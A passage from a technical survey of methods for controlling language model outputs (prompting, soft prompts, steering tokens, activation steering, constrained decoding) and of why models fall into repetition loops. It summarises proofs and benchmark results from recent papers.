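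(1 − α)² y_iᵀ H y_j + α(1 − α) v_0ᵀ H y_j + terms that are the same for every j

where H combines the matrices for queries and keys. The first term is the original score, reduced. The next one depends on j, so it can raise the score of one word above another's. If the second layer originally gave "salad" a score of 2 and "bowl" a score of 0, "salad" received 88% of the attention that the two shared. With α = 0.5, its score drops to 0.5. If the prefix adds 2 to the score of "bowl", the share of "salad" falls to 18%.

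Petrov and colleagues give this expansion themselves, and the attention maps that support their proof come from LLaMA's first layer. The proof and the measurement are therefore compatible. The abstract of the 2023 paper, however, goes too far in saying that prompts and prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". Genewein and colleagues quote a version with the weaker wording "may not be able to".

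Some of the restriction remains in the second layer. In the expansion above, the prefix raises the score of "bowl" for every word that attends to it, while fine-tuning could raise that score for "tomato" alone. Also, even when a map shows a large change, training may not be able to produce every change a task needs.

Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to a different part of the formula, the division of attention between prefix and input. If all positions matched the query equally well, 32 prefix vectors would receive half of the attention with a 32-token input and less than 1% with a 4,000-token one. Trained vectors can attract more than an equal share, but this leaves less attention for the input. A prefix that attracts a lot of attention may therefore cause the model to neglect the request, while one that attracts little may have little effect on a long conversation.

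Their experiments confirm that prefixes can do badly but don't settle why. With one training example per label, prefix tuning of Llama 2 7B reached 5.6% accuracy on 28 emotions and 21.3% on six-choice questions about dates, barely above random guessing. LoRA reached 36.2% and 67.4%. The gap was much smaller with Qwen2.5 3B, where prefix tuning reached 21.2% on emotions and 52.0% on dates, and LoRA reached 26.8% and 61.4%. Every method used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, of only 0.00002. Genewein and colleagues used 0.005 for soft prompts on much smaller models, so some of the prefixes may have failed because they were undertrained.

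The proposed remedy moves the learned part out of the softmax by adding a term φ(q_i)M to the layer's normal output, where M is a trained matrix and φ a simple fixed function. The learned part then no longer takes attention away from the input. With Llama 2 7B, the method scored 45.2% on emotions and 71.2% on dates. But it changes the network itself and trains 16.9 million values, about as many as a medium-sized LoRA, so it has little in common with a prompt.

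### Two examples that no prompt can teach

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that there are sets of only two examples that no soft prompt can teach a model with one layer. This holds however long the prompt is, even though longer prompts have more adjustable numbers.

Both inputs end in the same token but require different outputs, as when two requests end with the same quotation mark and need different names after it. Let t_1 and t_2 be the attention outputs at that last token without a prompt, and r_1 and r_2 the outputs that the rest of the layer would turn into the right answers. By the formula for prefixes, a successful prompt has to satisfy

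(1 − α_1) t_1 + α_1 u = r_1

(1 − α_2) t_2 + α_2 u = r_2

where u is the average of the prompt's values. The last token is the same in both inputs, so its query is the same, and so is u. Only the shares α_1 and α_2 can differ.

The inputs can be chosen so that t_1 and t_2 are at right angles to each other and to both r_1 and r_2. In the first equation, r_1 has no component in the direction of t_1, so u must have a negative component in that direction to cancel t_1. In the second equation, neither t_2 nor r_2 has a component in the direction of t_1, so u can't have one either. No u meets both conditions. The argument doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, so adding vectors to it doesn't help.

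Wang, Chauhan and colleagues built three datasets of this kind with ten-dimensional vectors. Adding prompt vectors stopped reducing the error once the prompt reached a certain length, but fine-tuning the network that follows the attention step brought the error almost to zero.

The proof depends on the model having one layer. In a deeper model, the vector at the final quotation mark already contains different context from the two requests when it reaches the second layer. The queries there differ, so the prompt can contribute a different u to each. The proof also requires an exact output vector, while a chatbot using greedy decoding only has to give the right token the highest logit.

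For deeper models, the same paper proves a limit only when any change in the input to an attention or feed-forward step produces a smaller change in that step's output. Different inputs to the model then always produce different outputs, so no prompt can teach it two examples that have different inputs but the same output. This condition restricts how large the prompt's vectors can be. In the paper's experiment with LLaMA 7B, the soft prompt's vectors kept growing during training until the error stopped falling, so prompts trained in practice may not meet the condition.

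Other proofs show that a soft prompt can be very powerful if the model is built for it. Petrov and colleagues designed a transformer that outputs any sequence when given the right single vector, because the vector encodes the whole sequence and the weights only decode it. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues designed one that a prompt can make approximate any function within a broad class. Real models are trained on text, which does not require them to develop such a decoder. The effect of a prompt depends on the frozen weights, and none of these proofs identifies a useful task that a particular commercial model could not be prompted to do.

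### One coin or two

Genewein and colleagues derive a limit on prompting from what a model has learned to expect, rather than from its architecture. Training on next-token prediction rewards a model for inferring what kind of source produced the text so far. In the ideal case, the model follows Bayes' rule. It starts with the range of sources in its training data, gives more weight to those that fit the text, and averages their predictions using those weights. A prompt then acts as evidence about the source.

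They trained small models on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence came from one coin, whose probability of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The ideal predictor for this data gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

A prompt can easily prepare this predictor for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After 100 flips with 20 heads, it gives heads a probability of 0.206, and its prediction changes only slowly after that. If each new sequence instead comes from one of two equally likely coins, with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the right strategy is to start at 0.5 and commit to one coin after a few flips. The table compares the ideal predictions for this task with those of the trained predictor, with and without a balanced prompt.

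| New flips | Ideal for two coins | No prompt | Prompt of 10 heads and 10 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 5 heads | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The balanced prompt concentrates the predictor's estimate near a fair coin, so the estimate changes too slowly with new flips. A prompt with mostly heads would bias it toward the 0.8 coin even when the flips come from the 0.2 coin. Every prompt leaves the predictor with a single range of likely values, and more flips only narrow it. But the task requires two separate peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, with nothing between them.

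This argument strictly covers only prompts made of real flips. Soft prompts can put a network into states that no sequence of flips would produce. This helped on the single-coin task, where a soft prompt of six vectors gave optimal predictions and the best six-flip prompt didn't. On the two-coin task, soft prompts improved the predictions but never made them optimal, even with 25 vectors, while LoRA and full fine-tuning did. Oddly, a soft prompt also came close to optimal on this task with an untrained transformer, whose weights are random, at least for sequences no longer than those used in tuning.

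There are exceptions. If the training data had contained only the two coins, a balanced prompt would leave both possibilities open. Genewein and colleagues also describe an artificial predictor that treats its prompt as a program, so a prompt can turn it into any mixture. A modern chatbot has some of this ability, because someone can describe the two coins to it in words, so the result doesn't imply that a chatbot can't handle them. The result suggests that prompts work best when they narrow down what a model already does, and that a behaviour unlike anything in training may need new weights. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to say what would count as new at the scale of commercial models.

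### The search for the best words

Written prompts share the limits of soft prompts and are also harder to optimize, because they can only change by whole tokens, while training can adjust a soft prompt's vectors in small steps. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^102 different prompts of 20 tokens, too many to try them all.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that finding the best hard prompt, meaning one made of words, is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard problem in which one must choose true or false for each of many variables so that every condition in a list holds. They construct a transformer and a task for which a prompt succeeds exactly when it encodes a solution, so a fast way to find such prompts would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The result holds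 even for a single question and answer, and under greedy decoding. But it is a worst-case result about always finding the best prompt for every model, and a developer needs only a good prompt for one model. Soft prompts avoid the search through words, although their training doesn't guarantee the best result either.

Yu and colleagues also proved that some tasks are out of reach if the prompt's length can grow no faster than some fixed power of the answer's length. For certain sets of questions, every transformer then has at least one set of answers that no prompt can make it produce. Short prompts fail simply because there are too few of them. There are vastly more possible answers of 1,000 tokens than prompts of 100, so most of those answers have no prompt of their own. Nearly all of those answers are gibberish that nobody would request, so the practical loss may be small.

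According to the same paper, the prompt's average effect on each token of the answer approaches zero as the answer grows much longer than the prompt, because the answer's own tokens take up more and more of the attention. This fits the finding of Canaverde and colleagues that models follow a rule less reliably late in a conversation, though their experiment didn't test the cause.

When the prompt is much longer than the question and answer together, two questions of the same length that end in the same token can get nearly the same answer. The difference between their logits shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 / (prompt length). If attention were spread evenly, a 20-token question after a 100,000-token prompt would receive 0.02% of it. Trained models can concentrate their attention on a few tokens, so the problem appears only with longer prompts. The theorem establishes that each model has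 a critical length but doesn't give its value, so it doesn't show that the long prompts in use today are too long. Prompts whose length stays in proportion to the answer can avoid both problems, but the proof covers only some specially built transformers.

The paper's last result is about testing. A prompt that someone has selected because it works on N examples may do worse on new ones. With a vocabulary of T tokens and prompts of up to L tokens, the gap between the two success rates is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

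(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

Keeping the gap below ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 199,000 examples for a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000. It takes so many because the guarantee has to hold for every possible prompt, including one that an exhaustive search has fitted to the examples. If a developer writes a prompt before seeing the test examples, a standard statistical bound gives the same guarantee with about 185 examples.

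## The methods compared on the same tasks

Experiments that run several methods on the same task and score the answers the same way are useful to a developer choosing between methods for a particular model. Proofs about what prompts can do in principle are of little help with that choice.

### One vector per behaviour, and one for "and"

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, compared written instructions with steering tokens, the soft prompts that training distils from an instruction. They trained one vector for each of 15 behaviours that a program can check. These covered five languages, four ranges of word count, three styles of capitalization and several sentence counts. To combine behaviours, they trained one more vector that stands for "and". For a short answer in French, the model receives

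question, v_French, v_and, v_10–50 words

The "and" vector was trained on pairs of behaviours while the behaviours' own vectors stayed fixed. A penalty kept it at right angles to those vectors so that it couldn't copy one of them.

The training of "and" left out four behaviours: German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences. Each had its own vector, so the researchers could test whether "and" would join behaviours it had not been trained with. "And" had also never been trained on combinations of three behaviours. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement, and the researchers averaged accuracy over all possible orders of the behaviours. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B, an open model. "Held-out" combinations include at least one of the four behaviours left out of training.

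| Method | Other pairs | Held-out pairs | Other triples | Held-out triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens without "and" | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Steering tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| Steering tokens with the learned "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
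| Learned "and" plus instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

Written instructions needed no training here, so their lower scores on held-out combinations show that these combinations are harder. When each behaviour was requested alone, written instructions succeeded 82% of the time for the four held-out behaviours and 95% of the time for the other eleven.

Steering tokens and instructions scored almost the same on single behaviours, at 92.0% and 91.7%, as one would expect when the tokens are vectors trained to copy the instructions. The tokens did better only when behaviours were combined. Even the comparison favours them somewhat, because each behaviour's vector had 50,000 training examples, while the instructions were picked at random from ten phrasings that nobody had optimized.

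Results with steering tokens also depended more on order. For triples, the gap between the best and worst order averaged 25.5 points with tokens, 18.1 with instructions and 15.2 with both. Another table in the paper gives 21.2, 15.1 and 12.4 for the same model, so the ranking is the same but the exact figures are uncertain. The paper also gives two figures for instructions on held-out triples, 54.0% and 52.1%, so the tokens led by 5.5 or 7.4 points, depending on which figure is used.

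That lead didn't carry over to every model. The next table shows accuracy on held-out triples.

| Model | Instructions | Steering tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.0 | 59.5 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3B | 33.8 | 33.9 | 43.4 |
| Llama 8B | 40.2 | 39.5 | 52.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 32.5 | 35.5 | 37.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 30.9 | 28.4 | 37.5 |
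| Gemma3-4B | 21.1 | 18.8 | 26.7 |

Steering tokens beat instructions by five to seven points on the Qwen models, but did no better or slightly worse on four of the other five models. A larger Qwen model wrote the training answers, which may have favoured the Qwen models. Using both together is the safer choice, since it beat instructions alone on all eight models.

Adding a fourth requirement, that the model answer in JSON, reversed the tokens' advantage even on Qwen3-14B. Instructions alone succeeded 64.4% of the time, tokens alone 53.5% and both together 67.5%. The average gap between the best and worst order rose to 60 points for tokens alone. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters, and the experiments didn't cover tone or other qualities that a program can't check.

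### Why activation steering suits tone better than form

The method that scored 0.1% changes the model's internal states. In its simplest form, activation steering replaces the state h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction associated with the behaviour and α is the strength. A common way to find v is to run the model on examples with and without the behaviour, average the states in each group and subtract one average from the other. The software then usually adds αv at every token the model writes.

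The vector pushes in the same direction throughout the text, which suits tone because almost any sentence can be more polite or enthusiastic. But exact form requires different tokens at different points. A closing bracket, for example, may be right at one point and wrong at the next.

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same goals at three levels of detail. For example, a model had to express enthusiasm, then express it through celebratory emphasis, then use the word "hooray". A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 4 for the goal, relevance and fluency. The researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one rating is low. The table averages their results for Gemma-2-9B over personality, sentiment and features of language.

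| Method | General goal | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Written instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Steering by difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Steering with a trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering matched a written instruction on general goals. On exact wording, the simple vector did hardly better than no control, and the trained one was still well behind the instruction. The researchers had chosen the steering strength on separate validation questions, so a careless setting alone doesn't explain the failure. The 0.1% in the comparison by Radevski and colleagues is harder to interpret, because the few answers that met the requirements had an average quality of 1.1 out of 5, and a vector that is too strong can produce broken text like this.

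*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence that the constant strength is part of the problem. In one task, a model had to copy a document into one JSON field and show a different behaviour in each of two other fields. No fixed strength gave high accuracy on both behaviours, and high strengths tended to break the JSON. When the strength varied with the context, the same steering vectors produced both behaviours without breaking the JSON.

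### Steering only the first tokens

A written prompt is given only once, at the beginning, but influences the whole answer. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked whether steering could work the same way. Their method, prefix steering, changes the state of the last prompt token, or of the five positions starting there, and then stops.

They first showed how one changed token can imitate an added prompt token in a single attention head. Let e_t and v_t be the attention score (before normalization) and value of an existing token, and e_p and v_p those of the prompt token. Steering gives the same output as adding the prompt token if it changes the existing token's score and value to

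e′ = e_t + e_p,  v′ = (e_t v_t + e_p v_p) / (e_t + e_p)

The changed token then receives as much attention as the two tokens together and contributes their weighted average. A suitable steering vector exists if some change to the token's state affects its key but not its value. The match is exact only in one layer with everything else held fixed, and it becomes harder to maintain as the prompt gets longer. The match therefore doesn't prove that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model.

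Similar algebra shows how a stronger push at one token can replace weaker ones at several. If attention stays the same, the required strength at token j is

β = λ (Σ_i e_i) / e_j

where λ is the original strength and the sum covers all the steered tokens. For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 1, steering only the first takes twice the original strength.

Zhu and Zhu tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer and did less damage to the model's general abilities, though full steering gave stronger control in some cases.

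Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box. Steering did better on refusals and on giving the answer in plain text. The researchers suggest that models box mathematical answers by default, so a request for plain text has to override that default. Steering generally handles form badly, and the plain-text result is only a small exception, because the task only required choosing between two formats the model could already produce. That is much easier than counting words or tracking brackets. The effect appeared after a long stretch of reasoning, well after the steering had stopped.

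### Prompting is hard to beat

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. They measured how strongly each method brought a requested concept into the answers and how it affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics and other abilities. No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting while keeping side effects as low overall.

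On the 2-billion-parameter model, prompts written by another language model raised the concept score by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2, while relevance to the user's request fell by 0.11. The strongest steering method raised the concept score by 1.31, but relevance fell by 0.48. That method, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), learns to imitate the effect of a prompt by adjusting the steering strength at each token. In the paper's own tests, it also compared well with prompting on concepts and personas, but prompting was better on the checkable rules of IFEval.

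The result depends on the task and the steering method. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a new method that beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion tests with all three models tested, but prompting was best at making the model write about a given concept. The findings of Yang and colleagues may also not hold for stronger models, because the two Gemma models are small and date from 2024.

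A steering method can also work on average but be unreliable on individual samples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but their effects varied widely between samples and were often the opposite of what was intended, so a developer needs to check individual requests as well as the average. The vectors worked better when the training examples pointed in similar directions. *Steering off Course* (da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found no improvement in many of them, and sometimes a decline.

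Prompting also came out ahead in an earlier study, *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024), which compared it with guided-decoding methods developed for models without instruction training. One of these, FUDGE, multiplies each token's probability by a classifier's estimate that the finished text will meet the requirement, which is close to the correction that ordinary masking leaves out. But when people rated Mistral 7B Instruct's answers from 1 to 10, those produced by a simple request for positive sentiment scored 8.11, compared with 7.49 for FUDGE.

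Prompting did much worse on structure. The model kept to one to five words in 72% of answers but wrote exactly five in only 12%. None of the methods tested, including prompting, ever produced exactly one noun or exactly two verbs. Guided decoding did better on some sentence counts. One such method, NeuroLogic, always wrote exactly two sentences when asked, while prompting did so 92% of the time.

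Models have since become much better at following single rules, as recent IFEval scores show. Enforced rules now also handle part of the problem, since an automaton can count words independently of the model. A noun count is harder to enforce, because whether a word like "light" is a noun depends on the sentence.

### Valid JSON under prompting, steering and enforcement

*From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares all three methods on one task. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, had to find personal details in a text and list them as JSON. Without steering, 86.8% of its outputs were valid. Steering towards good examples lowered this to 24.4%, mostly because of misplaced quotation marks, while fine-tuning raised it to 96.6%.

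The article's headline figure for an enforced grammar is 100%, but this includes outputs that a repair program fixed. Only about 86% parsed without repair, no more than when the grammar was not enforced. Some outputs had reached the length limit. The article's code also classifies tokens by their first character, so it can allow a token whose later characters break the rule. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about well-built masks, and its steering result comes from one small model.

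Papers that compare free writing with enforcement give better evidence on masks. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) used 99 requests for JSON that had to fit a schema. For every model tested, a grammar built from the schema worked best, a general JSON grammar came next and free writing was worst. In *STAGE* (2026), enforcement raised the share of Qwen3-4B outputs that fitted their schema from 92.1% to 95.2%, but the share of correct values fell from 69.1% to 66.9%. The engine also couldn't compile 53 of the 851 schemas.

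A mask can also do much more harm. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a very large open model, fell from 92.5% to 35.0% with enforcement. But averaged over all the models, enforcement changed first-attempt accuracy by at most 3.3 points on any of the four tasks. After retries, it did better than free writing on all four.

### Choosing a method

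The table lists results from these comparisons and the earlier tests of each method. The figures come from different models and tasks, so they show typical strengths and weaknesses, not an exact ranking.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Controls well | Controls badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Text input only, as in Eliav's tests of closed models | No training, but long prompts: 1,723 words on average in *AGENTIF* | Tone and exact wording: 2.96 to 3.21 out of 4 in the test by Xu and colleagues | Long lists: 4 of Eliav's 800 essays followed all 80 rules |
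| Enforced rules | The model's logits, or a provider's structured-output mode like those in *ExtractBench* | Can save time: Geng and colleagues measured 6–9 ms per token with Guidance and 15–17 without an engine | Structure: valid output rose from 65% to 86% on the 10–30-field schemas of Geng and colleagues | Content: correct values fell from 69.1% to 66.9% in *STAGE* |
| Steering tokens | Training access to an open model, as Radevski and colleagues had | 50,000 examples per behaviour in the same study | Two or three checkable rules: 59.5% on held-out triples with Qwen3-8B, against 54.0% for instructions | Four rules at once: 53.5% with Qwen3-14B, against 64.4% for instructions |
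| Activation steering | The model's internal states, which Zhu and Zhu changed directly | 72 pairs of example answers per concept for Yang and colleagues, plus side effects that grow with strength | General tone: 3.00 out of 4 for Xu and colleagues, against 2.96 for instructions | Exact wording: 0.09 out of 4 with a simple vector in the same test |

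## Why models fall into repetition loops

Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, can get stuck repeating one name when asked to list all 88 constellations in alphabetical order. In an example from *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the first 47 entries are mostly correct and end with Virgo, but entries 48 to 88 are all Volans. With its thinking mode off, the model fell into a loop in seven of eight runs at its default settings.

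The model may have started repeating itself because it was running out of names. Virgo is number 86 on the official alphabetical list, followed only by Volans and Vulpecula, so the model had skipped at least 39 constellations when it reached Virgo. It had two names left for 41 entries. Repeating Volans kept the list in alphabetical order and brought it to the 88 entries the prompt required. A program that enforced the number of entries would also have accepted this list. Lazaridis and colleagues found that rewording the prompt didn't prevent such loops.

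### Repeated words, repeated entries and endless corrections

Lazaridis and colleagues call it a soft loop when a model starts repeating one entry in a numbered list. The numbering continues, so the text never repeats exactly. In a tight loop, the model repeats the same few tokens until it reaches the length limit. When asked for every episode of the television series *The Wire*, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 fell into a tight loop in its chain of thought, repeating "S1E6: The Detail ... no."

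The researchers ran eight list prompts eight times each on four Gemma 4 models, with a limit of 1,536 tokens. The table gives the number of looping answers out of 64.

| Model | Thinking on: tight | Thinking on: soft | Thinking off: tight | Thinking off: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| E4B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 26B | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 31B | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

All the loops came from three prompts: the constellations and the series *The Wire* and *Firefly*. Lists of EU members, American presidents, noble gases, Marvel films and the 151 original Pokémon produced none, so a long list is not enough to cause a loop. The *Firefly* list has only 14 titles, but the models often repeated titles or invented new ones.

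With more room to write, the larger models failed more slowly, in what the researchers call doom looping. The model proposes a fact, rejects it, starts again and returns to the same fact, usually in different words. In one answer, the 31B model used thousands of tokens trying to name the sixth episode of *The Wire*, which is also called "The Wire". The answer included the words "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly". On the three difficult prompts, with thinking on and a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the 26B model failed to finish in 34 of 48 runs. Half of these runs ended in verbatim repetition, and in the other half the model was still correcting itself when it reached the limit. The 31B model failed in 32 runs, mostly through verbatim repetition.

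Programs that count loops miss most of these self-corrections because the wording changes. They can also flag good answers. The 31B model sometimes checked its constellations letter by letter, ending with entries like "W: (none), X: (none)", and the detector recorded some of these complete lists as loops. Five of the model's six soft loops in the table came from the constellations prompt, so some of them may be false alarms.

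### From decoding to data

Researchers first connected repetition with decoding. Holtzman and colleagues, who introduced top-p, showed that always preferring likely text tends to produce bland and repetitive passages. In 2022 Jin Xu and colleagues found that each time a sentence recurs, the model becomes more likely to write it again. In 2023 Huayang Li and colleagues found that models repeat themselves more when their training data contains more repetition.

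These explanations are compatible. Training data can teach a model that repeated text tends to continue, decoding at a low temperature follows even a slight preference for repeating, and each repetition then strengthens that preference. The problem became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, whose training texts contain a lot of restating, backtracking and checking.

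### How attention copies

Repetition can strengthen itself through attention. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, which are attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of the token that came next. After "53" and a full stop, for example, such a head can draw on the names that followed earlier full stops. While those names all differ, the head raises the probability of different tokens. Once several of the names are "Volans", their contributions add up and make another "Volans" more likely.

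The attention formula shows how quickly this can grow. Suppose that each earlier "Volans" has a score of 4 before normalization, and that the scores of all other positions add up to 40. After k repetitions, the share of attention that supports another "Volans" is

4k / (4k + 40)

This is 9% after one repetition, 33% after five and 80% after 40. Real attention heads are less regular, but the example shows how copying can grow stronger without any change in the model's weights.

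To test how much attention contributes to loops, Lazaridis and colleagues switched it off in one layer at a time during a single looping answer from Gemma 4 26B. Switching it off in layer 16 lowered the probability of the next loop token by 0.24, more than in any other layer. Removing the small network that follows attention in layer 26 raised that probability by 0.14, so this network had been making the loop less likely. When the researchers examined six more loops from each of two other Gemma models, the most influential layer was never the one they had originally chosen, so there is little evidence for a single loop circuit.

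### Why reasoning models start to loop

Copying helps explain why a loop continues, but something else has to start it. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied this with nine open reasoning models and problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They drew 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures and counted an answer as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Counting any string of ten tokens that appeared ten times would have raised the rate for one model, QwQ-32B, from 4% to 49%, but nearly all of the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula that the model used repeatedly.

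The table gives the percentage of answers that loop under greedy decoding. The models in the first row are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model. In this kind of training, called distillation, R1 is the teacher and the Qwen models are its students. QwQ-32B is the teacher of the OpenThinker3 models.

| Family | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 76 | 49 | 37 |
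| OpenThinker3, with its teacher QwQ-32B | 30 | 10 | 4 |

A student model that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 30% of its answers and its teacher in 4%, so Pipis and colleagues concluded that errors in learning are a major cause. The student also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its answers to the hardest and 13% of its answers to the easiest. Phi-4-reasoning was an exception to this pattern because it often solved an easy problem and then kept repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

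Raising the temperature reduced looping in every model. But even when the loops had largely disappeared, the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer answers than their teacher, because they were less efficient at finding the solution.

### An easy step and a hard one

Pipis and colleagues explain these results with a short proposition about what a model learns when it can't tell several situations apart. Suppose there are n situations, each with its own right next step. In every situation, the teacher takes the right step with probability 1 − p and a circular step, such as restating the problem, with probability p. The circular step is always the same, so it is easy to learn. The student recognizes that some forward step is due but not which of the n is right. Training makes the teacher's steps as probable as possible, and the best the student can do is

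P(circular step) = p

P(each forward step) = (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher takes the right step 70% of the time. The student has to split that 0.7 among five indistinguishable candidates, giving each 0.14, while the circular step keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the single most likely step, so it always makes progress with the teacher's probabilities but always circles with the student's, even though the student's forward steps total 0.7. At p = 0.3, three candidates are enough to cause this.

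The next table extends the example to other temperatures, assuming that the probabilities stay the same at each step and that the software doesn't discard unlikely tokens.

| Temperature | Circular step | Right step | Chance of 20 circular steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1 in 29 billion |

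At a temperature of 1, the long loops disappear, but the student still chooses the right step only 14% of the time. If every wrong choice eventually leads back to the same point, the student needs about seven attempts on average, compared with 1.4 for the teacher. This would explain why higher temperatures stop the repetition but leave the answers too long.

To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters to find a route through a small network of numbered points. A path leads from the start to a junction with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. The training routes moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Every step is easy except the one at the junction, where the model has to work out which branch leads to the goal.

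Under greedy decoding, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the branches were shorter, the right choice was easier to learn and the loops disappeared. In a version where the training routes sometimes explored a wrong branch, the model needed 67.4 steps on average at a temperature of 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

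A real answer showed a similar pattern. OpenThinker3 1.5B had to pair up twelve letters, arrange each pair alphabetically and calculate a probability, but it kept restating that each word consists of two letters in order. Pipis and colleagues cut the answer off just before the final loop and had the student and teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and only one of the student's, so the teacher had a good chance of moving forward from a point where the student rarely did. But steps in real reasoning are hard to define and count, so a few such cases can't show how many loops have this cause.

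### Returning to the same mistake

A model can also loop when it keeps working through a problem but makes the same error each time. In another AIME problem, OpenThinker3 1.5B had to count certain eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the mistake and reached the same contradiction several times.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a different set of training routes. At the junction, the route took one of the five branches at random. If that branch didn't lead to the goal, the route returned to the start and began again. An ideal model would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, giving one branch 0.25 and another 0.15, for example. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable branch, so even a lead this small decides the choice.

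Small errors do harm mainly because they persist from one visit to the next. If they changed each time, the model would soon try every branch. The same branch ranked first on consecutive visits 80% of the time, compared with 20% if the errors had been independent. On average, the model visited the branch it chose most often nearly twelve times, and found the goal in only 44% of cases. Copying its own earlier choices doesn't fully explain the stable ranking, because the second-ranked branch also stayed the same 60% of the time, although greedy decoding never chose it.

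A higher temperature works well against this kind of loop. Since the probabilities are nearly right, a little randomness spreads the choices across all the branches. Accuracy rose to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the routes were about as long as the teacher's. A small change in the training data worked even better. When the training routes were slightly more likely to take unvisited branches, the model never returned to a branch and always found the goal under greedy decoding.

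### How a few examples strengthen a loop

The same small models also provide evidence of how self-reinforcement develops. In the task with the hard choice, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training route in a thousand with one that circled forever between the start and the junction. These looping routes were too rare to noticeably affect the model's probabilities at the beginning of a route. But once the model had circled several times, its probability of circling again climbed towards one. Without the looping routes in training, this probability stayed roughly constant.

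A transformer therefore doesn't have to become more certain with each repetition. In this experiment, it learned to do so from 0.1% of its training data. Text from the internet contains many repeated passages, which could have the same effect in a large model.

Text that is already repetitive can also make a stronger model loop. OpenThinker3 1.5B later got stuck in a second loop on the divisibility problem, repeatedly checking the same sums of three digits. When QwQ-32B took over at that point under greedy decoding, all five of its continuations looped. It had corrected OpenThinker3's mistake every time when it took over from an earlier point in the same answer.

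### Problems chosen to cause loops

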